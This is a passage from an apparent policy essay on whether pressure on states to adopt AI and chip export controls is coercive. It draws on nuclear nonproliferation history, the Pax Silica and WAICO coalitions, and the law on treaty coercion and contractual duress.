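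Governments face more direct pressure when companies can't meet the condition without their help. Under EU data protection law, for example, companies can transfer personal data most easily to countries whose laws the European Commission has judged adequate, and a company can't change its own country's laws. Japan adopted extra rules for European data before it received a favourable decision in 2019. The AI Act contains a milder provision. Foreign laboratories can certify high-risk AI systems for the European market only if their country has an agreement with the EU, but manufacturers in other countries can use European laboratories instead. Not having an agreement is therefore less convenient for them but doesn't shut them out of the market.

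### Certifying whole jurisdictions

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a global system based on this kind of dependence. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions whose regulation of AI meets agreed standards. Members could then ban imports of goods from uncertified jurisdictions if AI was used anywhere in making them. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. The organisation could make both restrictions a requirement for certification.

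The proposal is meant to help enforce international standards without a world regulator. An organisation that certified jurisdictions could leave inspections to national authorities, whereas one that certified companies would need to examine thousands of them and might have to see their trade secrets. Trade restrictions would also give governments a reason to regulate even if they would prefer to attract developers with lax rules.

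Trager and his colleagues took their models from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The United States checks whether other countries' aviation regulators meet international safety standards. It downgraded Malaysia in November 2019, so Malaysian airlines could keep their existing American flights but couldn't add new ones. Malaysia improved its regulator and regained the top rating in October 2022. The penalty was enough to get the government's attention, but hardly severe enough to rule out refusal.

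Money laundering controls are a less comfortable example, because many of the countries pressed to adopt them had no vote on the standards. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of about 40 members, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, most of which are not members. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated that being listed cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of national output, a loss few poor countries can ignore.

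By the expected baseline, certification would be a threat to any country that already exports to the members. The moral baseline is harder to apply, because WTO rules forbid most import bans but allow some that protect life, health or natural resources. Malaysia challenged a similar system, under which the United States had since 1989 banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against how the United States applied the ban, partly because American officials insisted on their own methods and had negotiated seriously with only some countries. After the United States made the rules more flexible and tried to negotiate with the rest, Malaysia complained again and lost in 2001.

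By analogy, a member could defend a ban if it let other countries reach the same level of safety in their own way and had first tried to negotiate with all of them. Such a ban would be easiest to defend for products dangerous in themselves, such as an AI model that helps people make pathogens. Members would want to keep that model out even if the ban led no other government to change its laws. But if a factory in an uncertified country used AI to design a chair, the chair would not endanger anyone who bought it. Members would ban it only to put pressure on that country's government, so the ban would be much closer to the tariffs on Malaysia.

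The range of banned goods also determines whether a country could refuse. Suppose a country's exports equal 40% of its output, half of them go to members, and 60% of their value comes from work done at home. Let *s* be the share of those exports that involve AI. If the country found no other buyers:

loss from refusing = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × *s* = 12% × *s*

If *s* is 5%, the country loses 0.6% of its output and can reasonably refuse to join. If *s* rises to 80% because its factories start using AI for design and quality checks, the loss becomes 9.6% under the same rule. The country might have accepted the risk of staying outside when AI was rare. A ban limited to AI models and services would avoid this problem but would also give reluctant governments less reason to join.

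A larger membership has a similar effect, because it raises the share of exports that face a ban. The first states could join or stay out at little cost, while a country that joined last might have nobody else to sell to. The main defence of the Secure Chips Agreement is that nobody has a right to endanger everyone else. That defence also applies here if the standards cover only serious dangers to other countries and the late joiners had a say in them. It is weaker if the founding members use the standards to protect their own companies.

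The condition could also be unfair to a poor country that wants to comply but can't afford the engineers to inspect its AI developers, because it would lose its exports anyway. The United States eventually addressed this problem in part under its shrimp rules, by accepting individual shipments from uncertified countries if the boat had used turtle-safe nets. AI trade rules could similarly accept goods from a careful company in an uncertified country. But that would weaken the pressure on governments, and a reckless developer in the same country could carry on as before if it didn't export.

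Inspectors would have trouble applying a broad ban anyway. A customs officer can check a shrimp boat's nets, but nobody can tell by inspecting a chair whether an engineer used an AI model to design it, or whose model it was. Members would have to rely on paperwork from the exporters, who have a strong incentive not to disclose their use of AI.

The system would also put the least pressure on the countries whose AI matters most. If the United States or China stayed outside, most members would hesitate to stop buying its goods, and that country could retaliate with its own bans. If both joined, the system could put heavy pressure on nearly everyone else, but its standards would be limited to what those two governments were willing to accept.

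## Security guarantees and coalition membership as the condition

A military protector can be harder to replace than an export market or a chip supplier. A country can look for other buyers or rent computing power abroad, but few states are strong enough to take a protector's place, and the nearest one may be the state it needs protection from. The country can build up its own forces, but that takes years, and an enemy might attack before they are ready.

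Protection is also unusual because nobody has to mention it. A government that plans a tariff has to announce a rate, but an ally knows that foreign troops can leave whether or not a diplomat says so. Suppose that an AI control would cost a state 1 on the scale of welfare used earlier, and that losing its protector would cost it 80. Let *p* be the extra chance of losing protection if the state refuses. Weighing only these two costs, the state does better to agree if:

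80*p* > 1, so *p* > 1.25%

If the government instead stood to lose an export market worth 5, *p* would have to be above 20%. A slight suspicion that protection is at risk can therefore persuade a government that would ignore the same suspicion about trade.

If no official had linked the security guarantee to the AI controls, Nozick would not call this coercion, because his conditions require the coercer to communicate a claim. On Olsaretti's account, the state's agreement could still be non-voluntary if its ministers agreed because they believed that refusing would leave the country undefended, even if the ally never considered withdrawing. But if the risk of disaster is only 2%, the state could reasonably refuse, even though it is wise to agree, just as people reasonably drive to work despite a small chance of a fatal crash.

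### South Korea and West Germany

Governments rarely say publicly that they gave in for fear of losing their protector. The best-documented cases concern nuclear weapons, because historians can now read many of the records from the 1960s and 1970s.

In 1970 the United States told South Korea that it would withdraw one of its two infantry divisions there, about 20,000 soldiers. President Park Chung-hee's government began secret research on nuclear weapons the same year, and later ordered a reprocessing plant from France. Such a plant separates plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, from spent reactor fuel. South Korea promised not to build a bomb when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, but the treaty allows reprocessing under international inspection.

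American officials pressed South Korea to cancel the plant. They cast doubt on a loan the country needed for a nuclear reactor, and in December 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned that the plant could damage the whole partnership, including cooperation on security. South Korea gave up the plant in January 1976.

Sneider did not need to mention further troop withdrawals, since South Koreans had watched an American division leave in 1971. Compared with what they normally expected, his warning was a threat. The moral baseline is less clear, because the defence treaty between the two countries doesn't fix a number of troops, and the United States had good reason to be less generous to an ally secretly working on a nuclear bomb. But with North Korea's army close to Seoul, losing American protection would have been unacceptable, so if Park gave in to avoid that, he agreed non-voluntarily.

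The loan complicates the case because South Korea wanted American reactors as well as American soldiers, and the cancellation of the French plant doesn't show which mattered more. South Korea's interest in nuclear weapons also continued afterward and grew again when President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw the remaining ground troops. Carter shelved the withdrawal in 1979, and South Korea ended its weapons research around 1981.

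West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory. Three years later it began talks with France and Italy about making them jointly, but Charles de Gaulle ended the project in 1958. In 1963 West Germany signed a friendship treaty with France. American officials feared the treaty was a step towards a European defence independent of NATO, and they threatened to abandon West Germany. They also offered it a part in the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by sailors from several countries. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969.

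### Gerzhoy and Miller on pressure between allies

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argued that a protector must both threaten to abandon an ally and promise to stay if it complies to keep it from seeking nuclear weapons. The threat works only if the ally depends heavily on the protector. Many scholars had assumed that alliances prevent the spread of nuclear weapons by making allies feel safe. Gerzhoy argued that this is not enough, because an ally in a dangerous region can never be sure its protector will stay and will want its own weapons as insurance.

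Gerzhoy tested this with a detailed history of West Germany from 1954 to 1969. He found that its leaders wanted nuclear weapons despite American protection and gave up seeking them because of American threats and assurances. The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, found the history convincing. Miller noted that West Germany had perhaps the strongest American commitment of any ally, with hundreds of thousands of American troops stationed there. If reassurance alone could work, it should have worked in West Germany. He also cited Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

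Miller thought Gerzhoy was unclear about how much reassurance an ally needs. When President Lyndon Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force, West German leaders became interested in nuclear weapons again, although American troops were still in the country.

A single case also leaves room for other explanations. Willy Brandt became chancellor in October 1969 and signed the treaty about five weeks later. American pressure may well have ruled out the alternatives years earlier, but Brandt also wanted better relations with the Soviet Union, which had long demanded a West German signature.

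Miller's own research covers many more countries. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014), he asked why American sanctions against nuclear programmes seem to fail so often. He attributed this to a selection effect, in which the states most easily hurt by sanctions never start a programme, so the United States mostly ends up punishing states that can bear it. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 states would like a bomb and 16 of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters those 16. The other four go ahead, and sanctions stop none of them. Counting only the sanctions imposed would show four failures and miss the 16 states that the threat deterred.

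Miller tested the argument on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. The United States made its threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote them into law. He found that states that depended on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after that, as expected if the threat mattered. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller 2014), adds that a credible threat can stop an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

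Other researchers think threats mattered less. Alexander Lanoszka studied West Germany, Japan and South Korea in detail for his book *Atomic Assurance*. According to HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka’s Atomic Assurance*, he concluded that American coercion played a smaller part than people assume, and that an ally's economic or technological reliance on the United States was more effective in halting a programme. The South Korean reactor loan is equally consistent with his view and Gerzhoy's.

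Miller's selection effect implies that pressure behind AI controls will be hard to detect. If the most dependent allies tighten their export laws before anyone asks, there will be few threats and almost no penalties to find. But there would be just as few if those allies agreed with the policy. Miller could tell the two explanations apart because he had fifty years of data and a date when the threat became credible. AI controls are too recent for a test like that.

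### The EU–US Joint Statement of August 2025

On 21 August 2025, the European Union and the United States published a Joint Statement on trade. President Trump had threatened a 30% tariff on European goods but agreed to a ceiling of 15% on most of them. In the statement, the EU says it intends to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and plans to adopt technology security requirements in line with America's, to prevent leaks to "destinations of concern". The United States will try to make chip exports easier once those requirements are in place.

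That passage describes an exchange of chips for AI controls, and the EU had its own reasons to want it. The Biden administration's diffusion rule had put only ten of the EU's 27 members in the top tier, leaving Poland, Portugal and fifteen others facing a cap. The language is also cautious, since the EU only "intends" and "plans". Companies that had promised nothing would have to buy most of the chips.

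Another passage says the EU plans to buy much more American military equipment. But the statement doesn't promise to defend Europe or Ukraine, or make any such promise depend on chip rules.

European officials said openly that they had been thinking about defence. When the outline of the deal was announced in July, Maros Sefcovic, the trade commissioner, said it was about security and Ukraine as well as trade. A month later Sabine Weyand, the European Commission's most senior trade official, said that Europe had been under massive pressure to settle quickly because it relied on American security guarantees. Europeans had seen the United States suspend military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. Three days before the Joint Statement came out, European leaders were at the White House to ask for American help in guaranteeing Ukraine's security.

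Weyand's remark is good evidence of what the negotiators feared, though officials defending an unpopular deal also had a motive to say they had no choice. Neither she nor Sefcovic said the worry about Ukraine explained the passage on technology security. That worry may have persuaded the EU to accept the 15% tariff, while the EU could have agreed to the chip passage on its merits.

European governments were also afraid for Ukraine, which is not an EU member and whose people would have suffered first if America had withdrawn its help. Under Colburn's definition, that fear could make the EU's agreement non-voluntary only if European governments treat the welfare of Ukrainians as their own. Olsaretti's definition does not have this restriction.

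None of the main published texts (the AI Action Plan, the MATCH Act, the Joint Statement and the Pax Silica declarations) makes a defence guarantee conditional on AI controls. The closest is a bilateral statement of 11 December 2025, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), which calls economic cooperation "an indispensable part of our Alliance cooperation". But the statement attaches no penalty, and diplomats use such words freely. According to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026), Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, praised the United Arab Emirates' courage in a conflict and said that "current events" made an AI partnership with the country more meaningful.

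If an American official did tie security guarantees to AI controls, he could defend the link better for some controls than for others. American troops might one day have to fight an army equipped with chips made on an ally's machines, so the United States has a fair reason to care about those machines. It would be much harder to justify making an ally's defence depend on how lightly it regulates chatbots.

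### Pax Silica and what members get

The United States has been more explicit about the terms of coalition membership. Pax Silica began on 12 December 2025, when seven countries signed a declaration in Washington: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the EU joined on 25 June.

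The members say in the declaration that they will try to give trusted partners access to "the full stack" of AI technology, reduce excessive dependencies and cooperate on enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. They don't promise to adopt anybody else's export controls or to stay out of other organisations. At the launch, the State Department described the partnership as "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica With Allies*.

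In June 2026, 35 governments also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It supports a "pro-growth regulatory environment" for AI, which might be awkward for a government that wanted strict safety rules for models. But the statement doesn't define that phrase and sets no penalty.

The benefits of membership are modest so far. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that at the June summit the United States committed 50 million dollars in foreign assistance, announced a platform called Pax Pass to speed up the movement of valuable AI components, and presented a training programme with Stanford University. Split equally among 25 signatories, the money would be 2 million dollars each, roughly the price of 60 advanced chips. Members can also share in investment projects. ORF America's *The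 Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* found few tangible results and warned that the initiative would suffer if partners saw no clear benefits.

Membership in Pax Silica also does not protect a country from other American demands. The Netherlands signed in June 2026 and was still opposing the MATCH Act in November. Some governments may value membership mainly as a sign of closeness to Washington. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* argues that Pax Silica could change regional security arrangements, using the Philippines, an American treaty ally, as its example. A country that joins in the hope of better protection would be unlikely to want to be expelled, even if it gets little from Pax Pass.

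### The draft letter and Kazakhstan

Twenty-nine governments signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China leads the organization and describes its purpose as international cooperation on AI and AI governance. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, China is also promising developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, regional cooperation centres, and access for 30 countries to a weather-warning system that uses AI.

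A month later Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the June statement. According to the report as printed in The Indian Express, the draft says signing the Pax Silica Declaration is a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft doesn't name China. An American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways".

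Reuters couldn't establish when the letter would go out, or whether officials would change it first. No public report has since confirmed that the State Department sent it. On 7 September, *Pax Silica или WAICO*, by Radio Free Europe's Central Asian service Azattyq Asia, said that Kazakhstan was reportedly being asked to choose, but this may refer only to the draft. A leaked letter can still have some of the effect of a sent one, because all 35 governments could read about it in the news and an official had explained what it meant.

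Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 25 June and helped found WAICO three weeks later. According to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, it was still in both on 22 October.

Kazakhstan has good reasons to want both. Oil makes up about half of its exports, and the government hopes to build an AI industry as an alternative. China supplies parts of the technology, but the United States supplies the most important part, the chips. Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and the first opened late because the country was waiting for an American export licence. Kazakhstan now plans a 10-billion-dollar data centre with 100,000 advanced processors at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city. It also has bargaining power, because the United States wants its critical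 minerals.

### Whether exclusion from a club is a threat

Global Times quotes a Chinese trade expert who calls the American demand coercive. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, describes investment access as the carrot and exclusion as the stick. But losing a benefit is different from being punished, just as a member expelled from a tennis club because he won't pay the fee is only back where he was before he joined.

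Suppose a state's position is worth 100 if it belongs to neither the American club nor the Chinese one. Membership in the American club adds 10 and membership in the Chinese club adds 6, so a state in both is at 116. The United States then announces that no state may belong to both.

| State's position before the announcement | Chooses the American club | Chooses the Chinese club |
|---|---|---|
| In neither: 100 | 110 | 106 |
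| In the American club: 110 | 110 | 106 |
| In both: 116 | 110 | 106 |

A state in neither group still receives an offer, but a less generous one than before, because it can no longer reach 116. A state in the American club alone can comply by doing nothing. Only a state in both is worse off whatever it does. Relative to what it expected, that state faces a threat, much as the Dutch do under the MATCH Act.

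Whether it is also a threat on the moral baseline depends on what the club owes its members. A club may demand exclusivity when it needs this to function. Countries in the European Union, for example, can't negotiate their own tariffs, and they know this before they join. The Pax Silica Declaration contained no exclusivity rule when Kazakhstan signed it. An American official could reply that the declaration isn't binding, so members had no right to unchanged terms. That is fair, but Kazakhstan could still expect some notice and a chance to discuss the new rule. The United States could also complain that Kazakhstan joined a rival body only three weeks after signing.

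A member that passed confidential plans or American chips to China would defeat the purpose of the club, and the others could expel it. Joining an organisation that offers training places and weather warnings doesn't by itself defeat that purpose. The American official told Reuters that a country can't credibly be a trusted partner in one system while signing up to China's competing vision. That concern is a reasonable ground for keeping some information from Kazakhstan, but a weak one for expelling it before it has broken any rule.

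Even if exclusion is a threat, a state that loses only the club falls from 116 to 106, which is still above 100. Kazakhstan managed without Pax Silica until June 2026, so it could reasonably refuse. That would change if the United States also stopped licensing chips to countries that chose WAICO. The published extracts from the letter contain no such threat, but Kazakhstan has already waited for one licence and could expect to wait for another. Losing the planned investment at Ekibastuz, which equals roughly 3% of the country's yearly output, would seriously set back the government's plans but wouldn't put food or electricity at risk.

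As with the Secure Chips Agreement, an exclusivity rule matters more as the club grows. It also weakens the rival group, because each state that stays out of WAICO makes it less useful to the others. A country might then join Pax Silica even though, like Gruber's Mexico, it preferred the old situation. China could use the same method. Reuters reported that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, which would give it something to withhold.

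### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration, in which they stressed "coordinated efforts to address economic coercion". The text, printed by Tulsa Today, defines sensitive technologies partly as those that could give hostile actors "undue economic leverage over the participants". It does not define coercion or set up a procedure for complaints.

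China is the declaration's obvious target, because it has restricted exports of critical minerals during its trade dispute with the United States. But the wording applies equally well to some American conduct. India, which signed, had faced a 50% American tariff the year before. Singapore also signed, and a day later the United States published its new chip rule and the accompanying warning. A signatory could now cite the declaration when objecting to American pressure, but it would have no way to enforce it.

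American officials might answer that coercion means pressure for an illegitimate purpose, and that their purpose is legitimate. This answer relies on the moral baseline again and does not resolve the disagreement. China rejects the comparison from the opposite side. Its foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, according to VOA.

The signatures are little evidence of how freely the ten governments agreed, because the declaration imposes no specific control on any of them and a government had hardly any reason to refuse. They did win one change of wording, though the United States gave up nothing by accepting it. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that President Trump renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence" by executive order. A footnote defines the term as "artificial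 intelligence" for some participants. Fifteen other Pax Silica members didn't sign, but the signing took place at a retreat for founders, so their absence isn't evidence that they refused.

### Amodei's proposal to share the benefits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a much larger bargain in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, block or delay its adversaries' access to chips, and use AI to gain military superiority. It would then offer to share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei called the military superiority the stick and the benefits the carrot. He hoped that even adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same terms than continuing to compete.

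For a friendly country that has never had such technology, this is an offer when measured against the expected baseline. For an adversary, it is a mixed proposal, because refusing means going without the benefits while facing a stronger opponent. The coalition would also have made refusal worse by withholding chips from the adversary. Zimmerman's objection to the kidnapper applies here, unless the coalition had a right to withhold the chips.

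The benefits Amodei has in mind make the moral baseline harder to settle than it is for Pax Silica. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, and to help prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases. A country can reasonably decline a training programme more easily than a cure for malaria, and a coalition that could share such a cure cheaply might be in the position of Wertheimer's lifeguard, who has no right to bargain before he rescues anyone. It also matters what the coalition asks for in return. A demand to secure the AI models that come with the package would be closely tied to the models' dangers, while a demand for diplomatic support would not be.

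The coalition could avoid much of this problem by giving medicines away without conditions and bargaining only over chips and the most capable models. It would lose some leverage, but it would be clearer that the countries that joined did so voluntarily.

Amodei compared his plan to Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1953. The United States gave other countries research reactors and training in return for promises to use them peacefully. Many countries kept their promises. But India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada, with heavy water from the United States, and called the test a peaceful explosion.

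## When pressure invalidates an agreement and when it can be justified

A treaty usually binds a state that signed it under economic pressure. The International Court of Justice has never annulled a treaty on that ground, and governments declined to create such a rule in 1969. It is harder to say whether the state also has a moral duty to keep its promise and whether the other government was wrong to apply the pressure, especially if that government was trying to prevent a disaster.

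### Article 52 and the threat of force

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main agreement on how treaties work, deals with coercion in two articles. Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the state's representative, such as by pointing a gun at the foreign minister. Article 52 covers pressure on the state itself. It makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by a "threat or use of force" that violates the principles of the UN Charter, according to the text printed by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO).

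Until the twentieth century, most lawyers accepted that a treaty was void if a state's representatives had been coerced, but not if the state itself had been. *Article 51 Coercion of a Representative of a State*, a commentary on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, traces their reasoning to a Roman rule about heirs. An heir who accepted an inheritance out of fear had still accepted it, because he preferred it to what he feared. A defeated state likewise preferred signing to fighting on. The nineteenth-century jurist Johann Caspar Bluntschli thought that a state is always free as long as its representatives are. He regarded a treaty as void if soldiers surrounded the Polish assembly and threatened its members with death or prison, but only because the threats were against the members personally.

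After governments outlawed war, international law began to treat treaties imposed by unlawful coercion as void. Yáñez-Barnuevo (2022), in *The Nullity of Treaties Imposed by Unlawful Coercion, in Historical Perspective*, traces this rule to the Kellogg-Briand Treaty of 1928 and especially to the UN Charter's ban on the threat or use of force.

According to the commentary, Article 51 deals with a lack of consent, since a terrified envoy isn't really speaking for his state. Article 52 is a penalty for breaking the ban on force, and it stops an aggressor from profiting by an illegal act. A state that starts a war and loses it can't use Article 52 to escape the peace treaty if its opponents used force lawfully, even if it had no acceptable alternative to signing. So Article 52 doesn't depend on whether the state had a real choice, which is the question Olsaretti raises.

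The International Court of Justice has required evidence of coercion. In 1961 Iceland agreed that Britain could bring disputes over fishing limits to the Court. Iceland later complained that it had signed in very difficult circumstances, after the Royal Navy had used force to oppose its fishing limits. In 1973 the Court accepted that a treaty concluded under the threat of force is void, but it refused to consider such a serious charge without evidence and found that the two governments had negotiated freely.

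Article 52 will rarely help a state that regrets agreeing to an AI control, because it covers only the threat or use of force. Withholding chips is not a threat of force, and neither is threatening to withdraw troops from an ally, even if the ally fears that more than any tariff. If the Dutch government tightened its export rules because of the MATCH Act, there would be no treaty to annul, and a later government could repeal the rules if it was willing to accept the consequences.

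The convention also doesn't let a victim of force use Article 52 to void some clauses of a treaty and keep others. Even if the article had covered tariffs, Malaysia could not have used it to reject the export-control clause of its 2025 agreement while keeping the 19% rate.

### The attempt to add economic pressure

At the San Francisco conference of 1945, Brazil proposed extending the UN Charter's ban on force to economic measures, but delegations rejected the proposal by 26 votes to 2. When the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, was drafting the Vienna Convention in the 1960s, some members wanted the draft to cover threats to strangle a country's economy. The Commission referred only to force that violates the Charter and left it to others to work out what that includes.

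Many newly independent states thought the draft article was too narrow. AALCO's records show that most members of a sub-committee wanted to add economic or political pressure to it. At the Vienna conference, nineteen states, most of them African or Asian, proposed an amendment to do so. They argued that a rich country could ruin a poor one without sending soldiers. Western governments answered that nobody could say where ordinary bargaining ended and economic pressure began, so states would use the rule to escape treaties they had come to dislike.

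The sponsors may well have had enough votes, but a convention would have been of little use to them if the main trading powers refused to join. They settled for a separate declaration, based on a Dutch draft, in which the conference "solemnly condemns" pressure of any kind, "whether military, political, or economic", that coerces a state into concluding a treaty in violation of its equality and freedom of consent (United Nations, 1969).

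The declaration doesn't void the resulting treaty. Its preamble reaffirms that every treaty in force binds its parties, so a state can still be bound by what it signed even if the other government was wrong to apply economic pressure. The conference didn't explain when economic pressure violates freedom of consent. Its practical measures were to tell UN bodies about the declaration and to ask governments to publicise it.

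According to a United Nations history of the convention, the conference adopted two declarations in addition to the convention, including this one, so a state that joins the convention doesn't accept the declaration as part of it. The convention passed by 79 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. Zemanek, in *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, attributes such majorities partly to the moderation of many governments, which wanted to be able to escape a treaty one day but also to hold others to theirs. The compromise on economic pressure fits that explanation well.

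### Economic coercion as an unlawful act

A government can break the law by pressuring another state into a treaty, even if the treaty is valid. In the preamble to the United Nations' *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970), member states recalled a duty to refrain from economic coercion "aimed against the political independence" of any state. A document that the United Nations (2025) circulated cites a similar rule from a 1974 charter on economic rights. But these texts don't define how much pressure is too much.

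The International Court of Justice could have settled this in *Nicaragua*. Besides complaining that the United States had broken the commercial treaty, Nicaragua argued that American economic measures violated the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. The United States had ended its aid in 1981, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% in 1983 and stopped all trade in 1985. The Court held that a state intervenes unlawfully when it uses coercion on matters that another state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. It condemned American support for armed rebels on that basis, but said, with hardly any explanation, that it could not regard the economic measures as a breach of the same rule.

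After that ruling, a country would have trouble arguing that a chip ban alone is unlawful intervention, since the US economic measures against Nicaragua were much broader. However, the Court did not examine whether the United States had attached a demand to those measures, and disputes over AI controls are usually about such a demand.

Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, gave demands a larger role in defining coercion in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law* (2023). He argued that lawyers had confused two forms of coercion. In the first, which resembles extortion, a state demands something and causes or threatens harm to pressure another state to comply. In the second, a state takes away another's control over a choice, for instance by disabling the computers that count its votes, and need not demand anything.

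Milanovic's first form of coercion, extortion, fits economic pressure better than a test of whether the state's will was overcome, because a state that gives in to extortion still makes a choice. The MATCH Act resembles extortion because American officials would restrict Dutch exports unless the Dutch government changed its own law. A licence requirement that applies regardless of what the buyer's government does is different, because nobody has demanded anything of that government.

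A demand backed by harm is unlawful intervention only if it concerns a matter the state may decide freely. Dutch ministers say their export law is such a matter. But if states have a duty to stop their developers from endangering other countries, a state is not entirely free to choose its AI safety rules, and pressure to adopt such rules might not count as intervention.

The European Union put its own definition into law with the Anti-Coercion Instrument of 2023, the regulation that lets it respond jointly when a foreign government puts pressure on a member. Economic coercion exists when a country outside the EU:

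1. applies or threatens a measure that affects trade or investment;
2. does so to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act;
3. thereby interferes in their legitimate sovereign choices.

EU officials must consider, among other things, how severe the measure is and whether the country imposing it regularly uses such pressure. They must also consider whether that country has a legitimate concern that other countries recognise, and whether it seriously tried to settle the matter first.

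The MATCH Act fits the first two parts of the definition fairly well. The third depends on which choices count as legitimate, so applying it requires a moral baseline. American officials could say that they have a recognised security concern and that the bill provides for months of talks. A Dutch official might answer that talks held under threat of a penalty are part of the pressure. The EU would also be ruling on its own complaint, so its verdict would persuade few people in Washington.

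Governments that apply economic pressure also condemn it. According to *United States Seeks to Counter China's Economic Coercion*, the G7 group of rich democracies, which includes the United States, called on all countries in May 2023 to refrain from economic coercion. The next month, the United States and five other governments signed a similar declaration. These governments had China in mind, but the Biden administration had been pressing the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their chipmaking exports months earlier.

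Wright (2022), in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law*, argues that American courts have no reasonably determinate idea of coercion and don't need one. Article 52 gives him some support, because its heading mentions coercion but its text requires only force that violates the Charter, which is easier to establish than coercion. But dropping the word wouldn't solve the problem of economic pressure, because somebody would still have to decide which kinds of pressure are improper.

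### Duress between private parties

National courts have dealt with this problem for much longer. In English law, a person can escape a contract if the other party used an illegitimate threat to obtain it. For centuries, only physical threats counted. In *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), an Australian businessman agreed to pay off a rival who had threatened to have him killed. He might well have signed anyway for business reasons, but the judges released him because the threats were one reason he signed. By that standard, a state that accepted an AI control under an illegitimate threat wouldn't have to prove that it would otherwise have refused.

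Judges began to accept economic threats as duress only late in the twentieth century, and they accept them less readily than other threats. A threat to act unlawfully often counts, such as a threat to break a contract that a company needs to survive. But in *Pao On v Lau Yiu Long* (1979), one family threatened to abandon a share deal unless another gave it better terms. The judges called this "commercial pressure" rather than duress, because the second family had considered its position before it signed.

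A threat to do something lawful rarely amounts to duress. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court decided a case involving Times Travel, a small travel agency that earned almost all its income from selling Pakistan International Airlines tickets. The airline cut the agency's allocation from 300 tickets a fortnight to 60, and offered new terms if the agency gave up its claims to unpaid commission. The agency signed because it would otherwise have gone out of business. The court upheld the agreement because the airline had a right to cut the tickets and honestly believed it didn't owe the money.

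A state that agrees to an AI control to keep its chip supply may have had no acceptable alternative, but an English judge would probably still hold it to the agreement if the supplier had the right to stop selling.

Blackmail is the main exception. A person may be free to reveal a secret but can't demand money for keeping it, so they have to justify the demand as well as the act they threaten. By the same reasoning, a government's right to refuse an export licence doesn't by itself entitle it to demand whatever it likes for granting one.

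Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, uses two pharmacists to explain why rights matter so much to whether pressure invalidates an agreement. A private pharmacist sells a patient urgently needed medicine for a reasonable fifty dollars. Another works for a public service that must supply the medicine free, but demands fifty dollars for it. Both patients have little choice but to pay, yet only the second could fairly ask for the money back. Garnett infers that coercion normally releases someone from an agreement only if the other party threatened to violate somebody's rights. Those rights could belong to someone other than the victim, so a threat to violate a third country's rights would also qualify.

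Garnett means the rights a person has once everything relevant has been weighed. We normally have a claim to move about freely, but someone who keeps us out of his walled garden until we sign a contract hasn't coerced us in a way that makes the contract invalid. A chip supplier would say that its technology is likewise its own to withhold. Between private parties, a court can usually decide who owns the property, but governments often disagree about who owns what.

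### Fair conditions and binding promises

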